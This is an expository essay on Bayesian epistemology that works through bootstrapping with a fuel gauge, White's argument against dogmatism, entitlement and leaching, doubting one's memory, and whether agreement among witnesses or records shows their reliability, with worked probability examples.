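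The rule also shows that Roxanne counts the confidence in the gauge she would gain if the tank was full, but leaves out what she would lose if it was empty. If the tank is full half the time, learning that the gauge read "F" and that the tank was full would raise her credence in the gauge from 0.5 to 2/3, while learning that it read "F" and that the tank was empty would lower it to zero. After seeing the "F", she should give these possibilities credences of 0.75 and 0.25, so her expected credence in the gauge is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before.

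### Investigations that cannot lose

In 2010, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum based an objection to bootstrapping on a similar idea. In one of his examples, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if he has had any conquests and make up convincing ones if he hasn't, on pain of death. He spends a long evening telling the king about the hearts he has broken, and every story happens to be true.

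The king has learned nothing about Giacomo's love life, since he would have heard such stories either way. But a theory that lets people get justified beliefs from any source that is in fact reliable seems to imply that he is now justified in believing each story, and therefore the rumour. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. A person starts without justification for a claim, knows that they won't end up with justification for denying it, and knows that if it is true they will end up with justification for believing it. The person must know this beforehand. Someone who drills for oil where there is oil is bound to find some, but they don't know that when they start, so the drilling is a good test.

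The expected-posterior rule explains why a Bayesian can't conduct such an investigation. Suppose that being justified in a claim means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it, and that Roxanne starts with a credence of 0.5 that the gauge is reliable. She knows that if it is reliable, she will end up at 0.9 or higher. So if she ended up lower, she could infer that the gauge was unreliable, and her credence in its reliability would drop to zero. But she also knows that she will never get justification for thinking it unreliable. She must therefore be certain to finish at 0.9 or higher, which makes her expected final credence at least 0.9, while the rule requires it to equal her starting credence of 0.5.

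The argument assumes that Roxanne can tell what her credence is when she has finished. Reliabilists can resist the argument here, because they think whether she is justified depends on how the gauge actually works, which she can't see. She could fail to be justified without noticing, and so learn nothing from the failure. Titelbaum recognized this and concluded that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations probably has to give up either externalism or the closure principle called into question by Melchior's thermometer example. So the arithmetic alone doesn't refute reliabilism. But the justification that a reliabilist offers Roxanne would be odd, since it shouldn't make her any more willing to take a long drive without spare fuel.

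Both the objection and the rule need an exception for forgetting. If I know that by Friday I will have forgotten a good reason to doubt something, I can predict today that I will be more confident of it on Friday. Similarly, if a laboratory burned the notebooks from its failed experiments, we could predict that its staff would be more confident once they had forgotten that the notebooks were burned.

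### No Feedback

Under Weisberg's No Feedback principle, an intermediate step in an argument can't add support that the premises lack, and this applies to degrees of support too. If the last step has to give the conclusion a certain probability, the premises alone must make it that probable.

Roxanne's premises are the ten gauge readings, her intermediate claims are about the petrol, and her conclusion is that the gauge is reliable. The readings alone leave her confidence in that conclusion at 0.5, so she needs the claims about the petrol to reach 0.999, and No Feedback therefore blocks the argument. If she has a dipstick, its marks are among her premises, which then raise her confidence to 0.999 without the claims about the petrol. When the tank is usually full, a single "F" can raise her confidence to 0.64 but no further, while actually observing a match between the gauge and the tank would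 raise it to 0.67.

The principle also applies to cases that "reliability first" allows. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* adapts one from Weisberg, in which Charles knows that his barometer is either fairly reliable or perfect. Suppose "fairly reliable" means right 90% of the time, high and low pressure are equally common, and Charles thinks the barometer is equally likely to be fairly reliable or perfect. He already has excellent reason to trust it, but if he treats a hundred readings as certainly correct, he will count a hundred successes out of a hundred, which would favour the perfect barometer by more than 37,000 to 1. The readings actually have a likelihood ratio of 1, because either barometer would read "low" half the time. Knowing that a source is reliable doesn't entitle anyone to conclude from its readings alone that it is even more reliable.

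According to his abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'bootstrapping'*, Weisberg thinks bootstrapping misuses induction in much the same way as generalizing from a small or biased sample. Roxanne's use of the gauge fits this diagnosis, because her sample can contain only matches. In the same listing, Shyam Nair (2019) makes a related proposal on behalf of dogmatism, the view that experience can justify beliefs directly. Nair argues that dogmatists can accept each step of the reasoning if they deny the principle called cut, which says roughly that if A supports B, and A and B together support C, then A supports C.

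If "supports" means "raises the probability of", the gauge is a counterexample to cut. The "F" reading raises the probability that the tank is full from 0.5 to 0.75. The "F" reading and the full tank together raise the probability that the gauge is reliable from 0.5 to 0.67, but the "F" reading alone leaves it at 0.5.

Evidence can support a claim without supporting what that claim entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* gives the example of seeing a girl who looks just like Jessica. You infer that she is Jessica, and therefore that she isn't Jocelyn, Jessica's identical twin. Suppose she was equally likely to be any of the hundred girls in the school. Seeing her face raises your credence that she is Jessica from 0.01 to 0.5, but it lowers your credence that she isn't Jocelyn from 0.99 to 0.5, even though being Jessica entails not being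 Jocelyn. If you had followed the inference and ignored the probabilities, you would have thought you had found evidence that she wasn't Jocelyn.

I think this makes No Feedback look more like a reminder to check the conclusion against the evidence you started with than a special ban on circularity. Anyone who calculates the probabilities correctly obeys it automatically. It is more controversial as a rule for people who reason with plain beliefs rather than probabilities, and Douven and Kelp would replace it with milder restrictions.

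### Two claims that support each other

In the second-law loop, let *a* be the claim that the second law has held in the past, and *b* the claim that our records of the past are reliable. Many physicists would say that each claim is very likely given the other, but this does not imply that either claim is very likely.

Wolpert and colleagues show in an appendix how little actually follows. The probability that both claims are true can be worked out starting from either one:

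P(a and b) = P(a | b) × P(b) = P(b | a) × P(a)

Rearranging gives:

P(a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(b | a)

If both conditional probabilities are close to 1, the right-hand side is close to 1, so P(a) is approximately equal to P(b). Both could be high or both could be low. Wolpert and his co-authors describe circular reasoning as the mistake of then concluding that P(a) is close to 1.

Suppose that both conditional probabilities are exactly 0.99. Then P(a) and P(b) are exactly equal, and their common value can be anything above 0 up to about 0.99. (The upper limit comes from the fact that the chance of at least one claim being true is 1.01 times the common value, and can't be more than 1.) Here are three people whose credences all fit:

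| Credence in each claim | Both true | Only *a* true | Only *b* true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 |
| 0.50 | 0.4950 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.4950 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The person in the top row thinks it almost certain both that the second law failed and that our records are worthless. The person in the bottom row thinks the opposite. They agree about how strongly each claim supports the other, and neither is incoherent, so repeating the circular argument to each other won't settle their disagreement. An argument from *p* to *p* is the extreme case, since P(p | p) is 1 for any claim that isn't certainly false.

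The theorem doesn't help a critic of the second law either. As Wolpert and his co-authors stress, the circularity of an argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. They also prove a companion result for pairs of claims in which the first supports the second but the second undermines the first.

### What a circle can carry

Mutual support still makes a difference once there is evidence from another source. For example, a technician in a school laboratory adjusted an old balance using a box of brass weights, and checked the weights on the balance. An inspector gives each a 0.99 probability of being accurate if the other is. But the inspector distrusts the technician's work, and so gives each only a 0.1 probability of being accurate to begin with.

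The inspector weighs a standard kilogram from outside on the balance. The result is 81 times as likely if the balance is accurate as if it isn't, so the odds that the balance is accurate rise from 1:9 to 9:1, and the credence from 0.1 to 0.9. The inspector hasn't tested the brass weights, but they have a 0.99 chance of being accurate if the balance is, and only about 0.001 if it isn't. Assuming the test bears on the weights only through the balance, the credence in them should now be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.89. The test therefore supports the weights almost as strongly as it supports the balance. If the result had instead been 81 times as likely with an *inaccurate* balance, the credence in the weights would have dropped from 0.1 to about 0.002.

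It would be a mistake for the inspector to treat this new confidence in the weights as further evidence that the balance is good, and so raise its probability above 0.9. That confidence comes only from the standard kilogram, which the inspector has already counted. Averaging over whether the weights are accurate gives 0.9 for the balance, as before.

All the support in the circle of balance and weights came from outside it. For the second law, it is hard to say what could serve as the standard kilogram, since any other record seems to depend on the law too. Wolpert and his co-authors think that nobody can bootstrap to a high credence in both the law and the records without some prior assumption. On their view, the top and bottom rows of the table differ only in where people start.

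That conclusion may be premature, because the theorem applies only to someone who reasons back and forth between *a* and *b* and uses no other information. A reader of old thermodynamics notebooks can also use what is written in them. As with the gauge, whether the words favour the hypothesis that the records are reliable over the hypothesis that they are unreliable depends on how probable the words are under each. The reader needs some view of those probabilities before opening the notebooks.

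## Must we trust a record before it can count as evidence?

In the gauge and diary calculations, the reader started with figures for how often the source was right. Few people do this with their own memories. Someone who remembers locking the back door simply believes that they locked it. Philosophers disagree about whether that person first needs a reason to trust the memory.

### Dogmatists and conservatives

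Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, argues that perception, at least, can justify a belief without a prior reason to trust it. He calls this view dogmatism. If it perceptually seems to you that there is a hand in front of you, you have some justification for believing that there is, and that justification doesn't rest on your justification for anything else. You don't need to notice that you are having an experience or believe that experiences are usually accurate. Evidence that you are hallucinating would weaken or remove the justification, but you don't have to rule out hallucination first.

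The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* discusses a similar view, held by Michael Huemer, that covers appearances in general, including apparent memories. One objection is that some appearances are crazy. For example, it may simply seem to a crystal-ball gazer that the ball is right.

Dogmatism denies "reliability first", so it has to accept easy knowledge. Its opponents are usually called conservatives. Wright (2007) holds in *The Perils of Dogmatism* that the experience of a hand supports "here is a hand" only given suitable background information. In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) imagines that surgeons have amputated your hands and replaced them with plastic replicas that look exactly the same. For White, the look of your hands justifies you in believing that they are hands only if you have independent justification for thinking that nothing like this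 has happened. You can have that justification without ever having thought about the matter.

### White's argument

White's best-known objection to dogmatism uses only Bayes' theorem. Applied to the door, let *p* be "I locked the door", let E be "I seem to remember locking the door", and let S be "I seem to remember locking the door, but I didn't". If S is true then E is true, so P(E | S) is 1. Bayes' theorem then gives:

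P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E) = P(S) / P(E)

Since P(E) can't be more than 1, P(S | E) can't be less than P(S). Learning that I seem to remember locking the door therefore makes me more confident that I have a false memory of locking it, unless I was already certain of E or had given S a credence of zero.

Since *p* and S can't both be true, it also follows that:

P(p | E) ≤ 1 − P(S | E) ≤ 1 − P(S)

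My final credence that I locked the door can't exceed my earlier credence that S was false. To end up 95% sure, I must have started with a credence of at most 5% in S.

Suppose that these were my credences before I tried to remember:

| | I will seem to remember locking it | I won't |
|---|---|---|
| I locked the door | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| I didn't lock it | 0.04 | 0.16 |

When the memory comes, I discard the right-hand column and rescale what remains. My credence that I locked the door rises from 0.80 to about 0.95, and my credence in S rises from 0.04 to about 0.05. The memory is good evidence about the door because it eliminates the possibility that I left the door unlocked and had no memory of locking it (0.16), but it does not eliminate S.

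Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, state the difficulty using the conditional "if I seem to remember locking it, I did". In standard logic, this is false only if I seem to remember locking it but didn't. Dogmatism seems to allow me to learn the conditional from the memory, yet the memory lowers its probability. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, raises the same problem for the father's red table. Before he looked at the table, the father must apparently have had warrant for thinking that it wasn't a white table under red lights.

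A low credence in S doesn't amount to trust, however, since S may be improbable only because E is. Suppose I think there is a 1% chance that a crystal-ball gazer will predict a flood, and a 10% chance of a flood whatever the gazer says. My credence that the gazer will wrongly predict a flood is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, so I am more than 99% sure that this won't happen, even though I don't trust the ball. If the gazer does predict a flood, that credence rises to 0.9. To become confident of a flood by conditionalizing, I would already have needed a high credence in a flood *given* the prediction. This requirement is stronger than a low credence in S and much closer to trust.

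### Replies on behalf of the dogmatist

One reply accepts the mathematics but denies that it harms dogmatism. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, credits the idea to Nicholas Silins. Perhaps an appearance can't give me justification unless I already have justification for rejecting S, but my justification for rejecting S needn't be what makes the appearance justify my belief. Similarly, I can't learn anything by looking unless I am awake, but being awake isn't my reason for believing that there is a hand. This may keep dogmatism technically consistent with the mathematics, but we still need a justification for rejecting S.

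In 2007, Brian Weatherson took the conflict as a reason to revise orthodox Bayesianism. In a later paper, Jehle and Weatherson revise the logic. The proof that E can't raise the probability of the conditional divides the possibilities into those where E is true and those where it is false. In intuitionistic logic, "E or not-E" isn't automatically true, so the proof fails. They construct an example in which someone gives the conditional a very low probability, conditionalizes on E, and becomes certain of it. They add that this reply doesn't require adopting intuitionistic logic, because someone who is only a little unsure that classical logic is correct can also have credences on which E supports the conditional.

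Doubting classical logic may help the dogmatist very little, though. Suppose someone is 95% sure of classical logic and, assuming it is correct, has a credence of 0.5 in S. Their overall credence in S is then at least 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and learning E can't reduce that part of it. Their confidence in *p* can therefore never exceed 52.5%, compared with 50% for someone certain of classical logic. A dogmatist would need far more doubt about logic than this to explain how we become nearly certain of what we see.

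Kung (2010), in *On having no reason*, objects to the rule that evidence supports a claim only if it raises the claim's probability. Suppose you know nothing about a card game and spread your credence evenly over its outcomes. If you then learn how the game works, and the true odds match your credences, you gain a reason for those credences even though they haven't changed. The objection seems right, but it only partly answers White, whose argument also limits how high a credence can go.

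Miller's own reply is that White updates on the wrong proposition. Conditionalization is a rule for adjusting my other credences once one of them has changed, and the first change has to come directly from an experience. White assumes that the experience first changes my credence in E, a claim about my own mind. A dogmatist thinks that the experience also directly justifies *p*, a claim about the world, and so should let it directly raise my credence in *p*. White anticipated this reply and objected that I would still have to update on E as well. Miller agrees, but points out that the limit on my credence in *p* applies only if I update on E *alone*.

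If I became certain of *p*, no later evidence could shake me, which would contradict the dogmatist's view that justification can be undermined. So Miller recommends a more flexible rule, due to Richard Jeffrey, in which an experience may raise a credence to something less than 1:

new P(A) = P(A | B) × new P(B) + P(A | not-B) × new P(not-B)

Suppose my memory makes me certain that I seem to remember locking the door, and directly makes me 99% confident that I did lock it (*p*). My credence in S, which was 0.04, can now be at most 0.01, and my confidence in *p* exceeds White's limit of 0.96.

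Miller shows that dogmatism and Bayesianism are consistent. But Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge has the same form, since she looked at the gauge and moved directly to "the tank is full". The probability calculus doesn't rule out her first step or mine. Miller accepts that the formalism doesn't determine which direct changes are rational, or when a doubt should prevent one. The dogmatist therefore needs some other reason to allow the step for memory and forbid it for the gauge.

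The reply is also less useful for written records, since the reader of a diary sees only the words and has to infer the weather. White's limit applies to that inference, where S is "the page has 'rain' on it, but it was dry". A dogmatist might still trust perception and memory from the start and use them to check diaries.

### Where could prior trust come from?

Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?*, holds that we are entitled to accept some propositions without evidence, so we may have a warrant we did nothing to earn. He calls these propositions cornerstones. If I had no warrant for a cornerstone, I couldn't rationally claim warrant for any belief in the area that depends on it. "My memory is broadly reliable" is plausibly a cornerstone for beliefs about my past. The sequel, *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), opens with Wittgenstein's comparison of such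 propositions to the hinges on which a door turns.

The main objection, first formulated by Wright, is called leaching. If I have no evidence for a cornerstone, the risk that it is wrong seems to seep into everything that rests on it. Suppose I accept that my memory is reliable, but give this a credence of only 0.9. I clearly remember a coin landing heads. If my memory is reliable, the coin landed heads, and if it is worthless, the chance is still one half, so my credence in heads should be 0.95. Even if I am entitled to accept the cornerstone that my memory is reliable, I can't be 99% sure that the coin landed heads. Wright holds that we can admit the risk in accepting cornerstones and keep our claims to ordinary knowledge. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the objection still stands, while *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (Moretti and Wright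 2022) returns to it in defence of Wright's position.

A companion objection is known as alchemy. If I reason that I remember locking the door, so I locked it, so this memory isn't false, I seem to have turned a mere entitlement to trust the memory into evidence that it is accurate. *Entitlement leaching and counter closure* traces both problems to the principle that justification carries over to whatever a justified belief entails, and *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright underestimates the alchemy problem. White's inequality helps Wright somewhat, because it shows that the memory doesn't raise the probability of the conclusion that it isn't false.

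Alternatively, we might have a priori justification for trusting our faculties, which doesn't depend on experience. Cohen tried to supply it with his reasoning about coloured cards still in their box. Pryor mentions other proposals, such as a general presumption that our senses work, or the claim that dreams and demons are unlikely to produce experiences as orderly as ours. He finds none of them fully convincing, because deception by a demon seems to be a possibility we can't reject out of hand. But such a possibility can still be very improbable. Cohen's argument raised a harder problem, which is how anyone could discover a fact about human faculties by thought alone.

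The remaining option is simply to choose a prior that favours reliable memories and records. This is coherent, but so is choosing a prior that favours unreliable ones. Bradley (2020) calls the origin of priors "a sore point for Bayesians" in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*.

A choice of prior can also have strange consequences. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, considers giving a prior close to zero to any hypothesis on which large numbers of creatures are badly deceived about their past. Suppose we could create such creatures in computer simulations, and we build a machine that will create them only if a nuclear war starts. If we give those hypotheses such a low prior, we must expect either that every attempt to build the machine will mysteriously fail, or that there will be no nuclear war, even though the machine would do nothing to prevent one. We could avoid this result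 by ruling out every hypothesis on which such creatures *might* exist, but that would also rule out many worlds in which nobody ends up deceived.

### When you doubt your own memory

Even with a suitable prior, conditionalization also depends on memory. Bradley explains that the rule applies only if a person is certain that the only change between the earlier and later times is that they have learned E. They must not have forgotten anything or come to suspect that they have. A reader who conditionalizes on a diary entry today relies on credences formed from years of earlier evidence, and therefore on having kept that evidence correctly.

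In 2003, Frank Arntzenius devised a case that poses a problem for conditionalization, and Elga uses a version of it. Two routes lead to Shangri-La. Anyone who arrives by route A has their memory of the journey replaced by a false memory of route B, but still remembers correctly what they sang on the way. An acolyte who knows this tosses a fair coin to choose her route and takes route B. She tosses another to choose her song and sings about peace. Just before entering the city, she is certain that she took route B. Once inside, she should be only 50% confident, because she would have this memory whichever way she had come. Yet nobody has tampered with her memory, and she hasn't forgotten anything. Conditionalization can't describe this change, since it can never reduce a credence of 1.

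Bradley's remedy is to treat forgetting as the reverse of learning. On Saturday, David has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis G, and would have a credence of 0.9 in it if he learned E. On Sunday he learns E and moves to 0.9. If he forgets E on Monday, and nothing else changes, he should go back to 0.5. Suppose instead that on Monday he still remembers E but learns that a drug has made him unable to reason reliably from it. Bradley argues that he should keep his credence of 1 in E but return to 0.5 in G, just as if he had forgotten E. If he is only half confident in his reasoning, his credence in G should be halfway between the two, at 0.7.

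Bradley argues that people who distrust their memory can still find out what their earlier credences were. Rational people must have some method for arriving at priors, and they can use it again. If several priors would be rational and they can't tell which one they had, they can average over the candidates, weighting each by how likely it is to have been theirs. This works only if they still trust the method.

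Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys several related proposals that respond to evidence loss, among other problems. Roughly, a person keeps fixed starting credences and uses them to work out their current ones from their total current evidence. In 1983, Brian Skyrms described such a system, which would store the original prior and a list of everything learned since, and compute a credence whenever it needed one. For someone who distrusts their memory, though, the list is another record whose reliability they can question.

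On Elga's proposal, the acolyte should start from her present credences and set aside, or *bracket*, her trust in her memory of the route. Then she should conditionalize on the fact that her memory produced this output, and not on the output's being true. People do much the same when they discover that an acquaintance is a liar. They stop accepting what he says, and treat the fact that he said it as evidence. The proposal doesn't send the acolyte back to any earlier credence. Before the journey, her credence that she would sing about peace was 0.5, so if she went back to all her credences from that time, she would lose her memory of the song, which she has no reason to doubt. (Bradley's rule needn't have this result, since it applies only to inferences that the person doubts.)

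Bracketing a memory doesn't always make it worthless. Suppose that only a randomly chosen 30% of those who arrive by route A get the false memory. The acolyte would certainly seem to remember route B if she had taken it, and would have a 30% chance of seeming to remember it if she hadn't. If she seems to remember route B, her credence that she took it should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 0.77.

The method works because the acolyte doubts only one memory and can use the rest of what she knows to work out the 30% and the 50%. Someone who doubted nearly all their memories at once would have to set aside nearly everything they believe about the world, then work out how probable their apparent memories are given what is left. Elga doubts that anyone could specify those credences precisely enough to get an answer, and suggests that bracketing may give no verdict in that case.

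### Squiggles in a notebook

Bracketing a physicist's notebook means claiming only that the page has "0.64" written on it, rather than that the ball fell for 0.64 seconds. Wolpert and colleagues start from this weaker claim. The marks can't establish by themselves that anyone did the experiments, and they say that a priori reasoning can't establish it either. On their account, a scientist has to adopt a prior about what happens in the world which, together with the probability of the marks on each hypothesis, makes it very likely that the records are reliable.

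White's argument shows why the marks alone aren't enough to establish that somebody did the experiments. Let S be "the notebook contains exactly these marks, and nobody did the experiments". S entails the marks, so reading them can't count against it. The rival claim, "the notebook contains exactly these marks, and somebody did the experiments", also entails them, so reading the notebook doesn't change the ratio of the two claims' probabilities.

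A reader need not trust the notebook before opening it. Suppose a reader gives only a 10% chance that the experiments took place. The reader thinks real experiments would have a 50% chance of producing timings with about this much scatter around Newton's prediction, while invented timings would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing it. The timings then raise the odds that the experiments took place from 1:9 to 500:9, and the reader's credence from 0.1 to about 0.98. So the prior that Wolpert and his co-authors require needn't include high initial confidence in the notebook, but it must include something like the 50% and the 1 in 1,000. Those figures depend on what the reader believes about stopwatches, ink and the habits of forgers.

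## Can agreement among records show that they are reliable?

A reader who knows nothing about forgers' habits can still look for a second notebook and compare the two. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used this kind of comparison to defend memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each witness may be unreliable and the story unlikely, but there are so many false stories to choose from that several false witnesses would hardly ever choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing repeatedly from a huge number of marbles and getting the only white one every time. He thought that memories that fit together support one another in the same way.

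### Two notes about a raffle

Two villagers each wrote down the winning ticket in a raffle with 100 tickets. If both notes are reliable, meaning always right, they must agree. If both are unreliable, and each villager wrote a number at random, the chance that they agree is 0.01. Agreement therefore favors reliability by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.01, or 100. If the notes match, a reader who gave them a 0.5 chance of being reliable should raise that to about 0.99, and a reader who started at 0.01 should raise it to about 0.5.

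The test didn't require anyone to know which ticket won, and it was a real test because the notes could have disagreed. Tomoji Shogenji defended this kind of reasoning in *Self-dependent justification without circularity* (2000) and returned to the subject in *Reductio, Coherence, and the Myth of Epistemic Circularity* (2013). In the earlier paper, Shogenji claims that testing a source by its own outputs is often ordinary Bayesian confirmation. The tester doesn't have to assume that the outputs are true, only that they would be more likely to turn out as they did if the source were reliable.

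That last assumption can easily fail. Suppose both villagers missed the draw and copied the number from a newspaper that had misprinted it. Unreliable notes would then agree every time, just as reliable ones do, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

Suspecting that notes were copied also greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that two unreliable notes would share a source, the probability that they would agree is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, and the ratio falls from 100 to about 9. Finding more notes barely helps. Ten unreliable notes with independent errors would all match about once in 10¹⁸ raffles, but ten copies of one misprint always match, so the 10% chance of a shared source keeps the ratio below 10.

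### Does each record need some credibility of its own?

In a passage quoted by Roche in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), Lewis says that each memory must start with some credibility, though we needn't know how much. Otherwise, no amount of agreement among memories would make any of them credible. The events in a novel also agree with one another, but that is no reason to believe them.

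Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's witness example showed the opposite. If the witnesses are independent, he argued, enough agreement among them will leave truth-telling as the only explanation for it, even if we know that they are all habitual liars.

Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions. Let A be the claim that both witnesses make, and let E₁ and E₂ be their reports. The witnesses are independent if, once we fix whether A is true, one report makes no difference to the probability of the other. In that case:

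posterior odds on A = prior odds × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not-A) × P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not-A)

If E₁ alone would not change the probability of A, its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of E₂, so their combined likelihood ratio is 1 × 1 = 1, and adding more reports of this quality would not change it.

This is compatible with the large effect of agreement in the raffle, because each raffle note was some evidence on its own. A reader who gives one note an even chance of being reliable, and sees "37" on it, should raise the probability that 37 won from 0.01 to 0.505.

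Roche's example shows when a witness's testimony is worthless. There are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Each witness is either a truth-teller, who always names the criminal, or a liar, who always names somebody innocent. If Smith is guilty, only truth-tellers will name Smith. If Smith is innocent, only liars will, and each liar will pick Smith one time in nine because there are nine innocent suspects. When liars are nine times as common as truth-tellers, a witness is equally likely to name Smith whether Smith is guilty or innocent. If twenty such witnesses all named Smith, the probability of Smith's guilt would still be 0.1.

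With a better mix of witnesses, the numbers move quickly:

| Witnesses who name Smith | 10% are truth-tellers | 20% are truth-tellers | 50% are truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.87 | above 0.999 |

In the middle column, every witness is four times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, yet the testimony of five of them still makes Smith's guilt quite probable. BonJour was right about habitual liars to that extent. Roche suggests that BonJour meant this, and that he took a witness with "no credibility" to be one whose testimony leaves the claim's probability at 0.5, not one whose testimony leaves it unchanged. Olsson objects that a coherentist can't accept this defense of BonJour, since such witnesses already have some credibility before anybody compares their testimony. Roche answers that coherentists deny only that a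 belief can be *justified* by itself, and can accept that beliefs are correlated with the truth.

Roche's answer seems fair as a defence of coherentism, but it concedes Lewis's point. Agreement strengthens whatever evidence the individual records provide, so anyone who relies on agreement has to think that the records provide some evidence individually.

### How many ways are there to be wrong?

If there had been two suspects instead of ten, testimony from an even mix of liars and truth-tellers would have been no evidence of who was guilty, because a liar would have had only one false name to give. Agreement is strong evidence only when there are many possible errors and the records that are wrong don't all make the same one.

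In *Can we trust our memories?*, Olsson and Shogenji (2004) find Lewis essentially right that agreement does not make independent items more probable when they have no credibility of their own, though they find a slight flaw in his account of independence. But Lewis also needed agreement to make a memory probable enough to rely on, and they conclude that this depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour one.

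The raffle calculation relied on the principle for its assumption that a careless villager was equally likely to write any number. Suppose instead that people who have forgotten the number write "7" half the time. The probability that both notes have "7" on them is then 0.25 if they are unreliable and only 0.01 if they are reliable, since ticket 7 wins one raffle in a hundred. A match on "7" now favours the hypothesis that the notes are unreliable by 25 to 1. The reader can't learn from the two notes alone how forgetful people choose numbers.

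### Weakening independence

Huemer later concluded, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), that the 1997 proof used a stronger independence condition than coherentists need. Independence is required to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and a weaker condition is enough for that. The weaker condition is that, given that the first witness asserts A, the second is more likely to assert it if A is true than if A is false. Under this condition, reports that provide no evidence for A individually can still support it together.

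A cipher has this property. Suppose a message sheet and a key sheet each show a 1 or a 0, matching digits mean "yes", different digits mean "no", and the sender chose the key by tossing a coin. Neither sheet alone gives any evidence about the answer, but the two together determine it. But two 0s mean "yes" just as two 1s do. Huemer noticed that the weaker condition has the same awkward result for witnesses, since if neither asserts A, their joint silence becomes evidence for A.

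To avoid this, Huemer redefines a worthless report as one that fails to raise the probability of A when the other witness doesn't back it up. This removes the problem of the silent witnesses, but it seems to bring back Lewis's requirement. Before we hear from the second witness, the probability of A given the first report is an average of its value if the second witness agrees and its value if they don't. The first value is above the prior and the second equals it, so the average is above the prior. Each report therefore has some credibility in Lewis's sense. Huemer, who still finds coherentism implausible, claims only that probability theory doesn't refute it.

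Ted Poston argued in 2021 that the impossibility proof is an artefact of the probabilistic framework and doesn't affect theories that understand coherence in terms of explanation. His argument may save a theory of justification, but a reader who wants to know how much to trust a record still needs a probability.

### Records that fit without repeating each other

Most records that support each other are about different things. In Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), one source says that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Bovens and Hartmann assume that each source responds only to the fact it reports on, and not to the other facts or the other reports. They also assume that all the sources are equally good. Each one reports a claim with probability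 *p* if it is true and *q* if it is false, where *p* is greater than *q* and *q* is greater than zero. Writing *x* for *q*/*p*, they derive:

P(all *n* claims true | all *n* reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here a₀ is the prior probability that every claim is true, a₁ the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on.

Suppose that three claims have a 0.1 chance of all being true, and that *x* is 0.5. If the claims are either all true or all false, so that a₃ is 0.9, the three reports raise the chance that all are true to 0.47. If the claims fit loosely, with a₁ and a₂ both 0.4 and a₃ at 0.1, the chance rises only to 0.24. A good fit therefore helps here, but if *x* is 1, which means that the sources report true and false claims equally often, the chance stays at 0.1 in both cases.

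We can't even say in general that the better-fitting story is more likely to be true. For example, suppose two stories both have an a₀ of 0.1, but a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.2, 0 and 0.7 in the first and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 in the second. When *x* is 0.5, the first story is more probable after the reports, at 0.35 compared with 0.30. When the sources are much better, at *x* = 0.1, the second is more probable, at 0.85 compared with 0.83. Bovens and Hartmann use reversals like this to prove that, on any measure of coherence, a more coherent story is sometimes less likely to be true, even with other things equal. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, proposed that greater coherence might instead make it more probable that the *sources* are reliable, and found that some measures have this property in the most basic case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of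 Philosophy, Schubert later proved that no measure has it in general.

### When the reliability is unknown

The formula takes *p* and *q* as given, so it is of little use to somebody who wants to find out how good the sources are. Bovens and Olsson (2000) point out in *Coherentism, reliability and Bayesian networks* that calling a source "dubious" may mean either that we know it is mediocre or that we don't know whether it is excellent or useless. They note that the value of coherence depends on which we mean.

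In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model an instrument that is either perfect or a randomizer. A randomizer gives a positive reading with a fixed probability, whatever the facts are. In one example, the instrument has a 20% chance of being perfect, a randomizer gives positives 20% of the time, and the effect the instrument looks for has a 50% chance of being present. Two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis under test from 0.5 to 0.80. Two positives from separate instruments of the same kind raise it only to 0.77.

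Oddly, two positive results from the same instrument support the hypothesis more strongly than one from each of two instruments. This is because the repeated positive also raises the probability that the instrument is perfect from 0.2 to 0.76, while with separate instruments the probability for each rises to only 0.46. The inference resembles bootstrapping, but it relies on two outside beliefs the reader has brought in: that a perfect instrument would give a positive half the time, and that a broken one would seldom do so.

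The result also requires a broken instrument to produce each reading independently. If it instead always repeated its first reading, the second reading would add no evidence, and the probability that the instrument was perfect would stay at 0.38, its value after the first reading.

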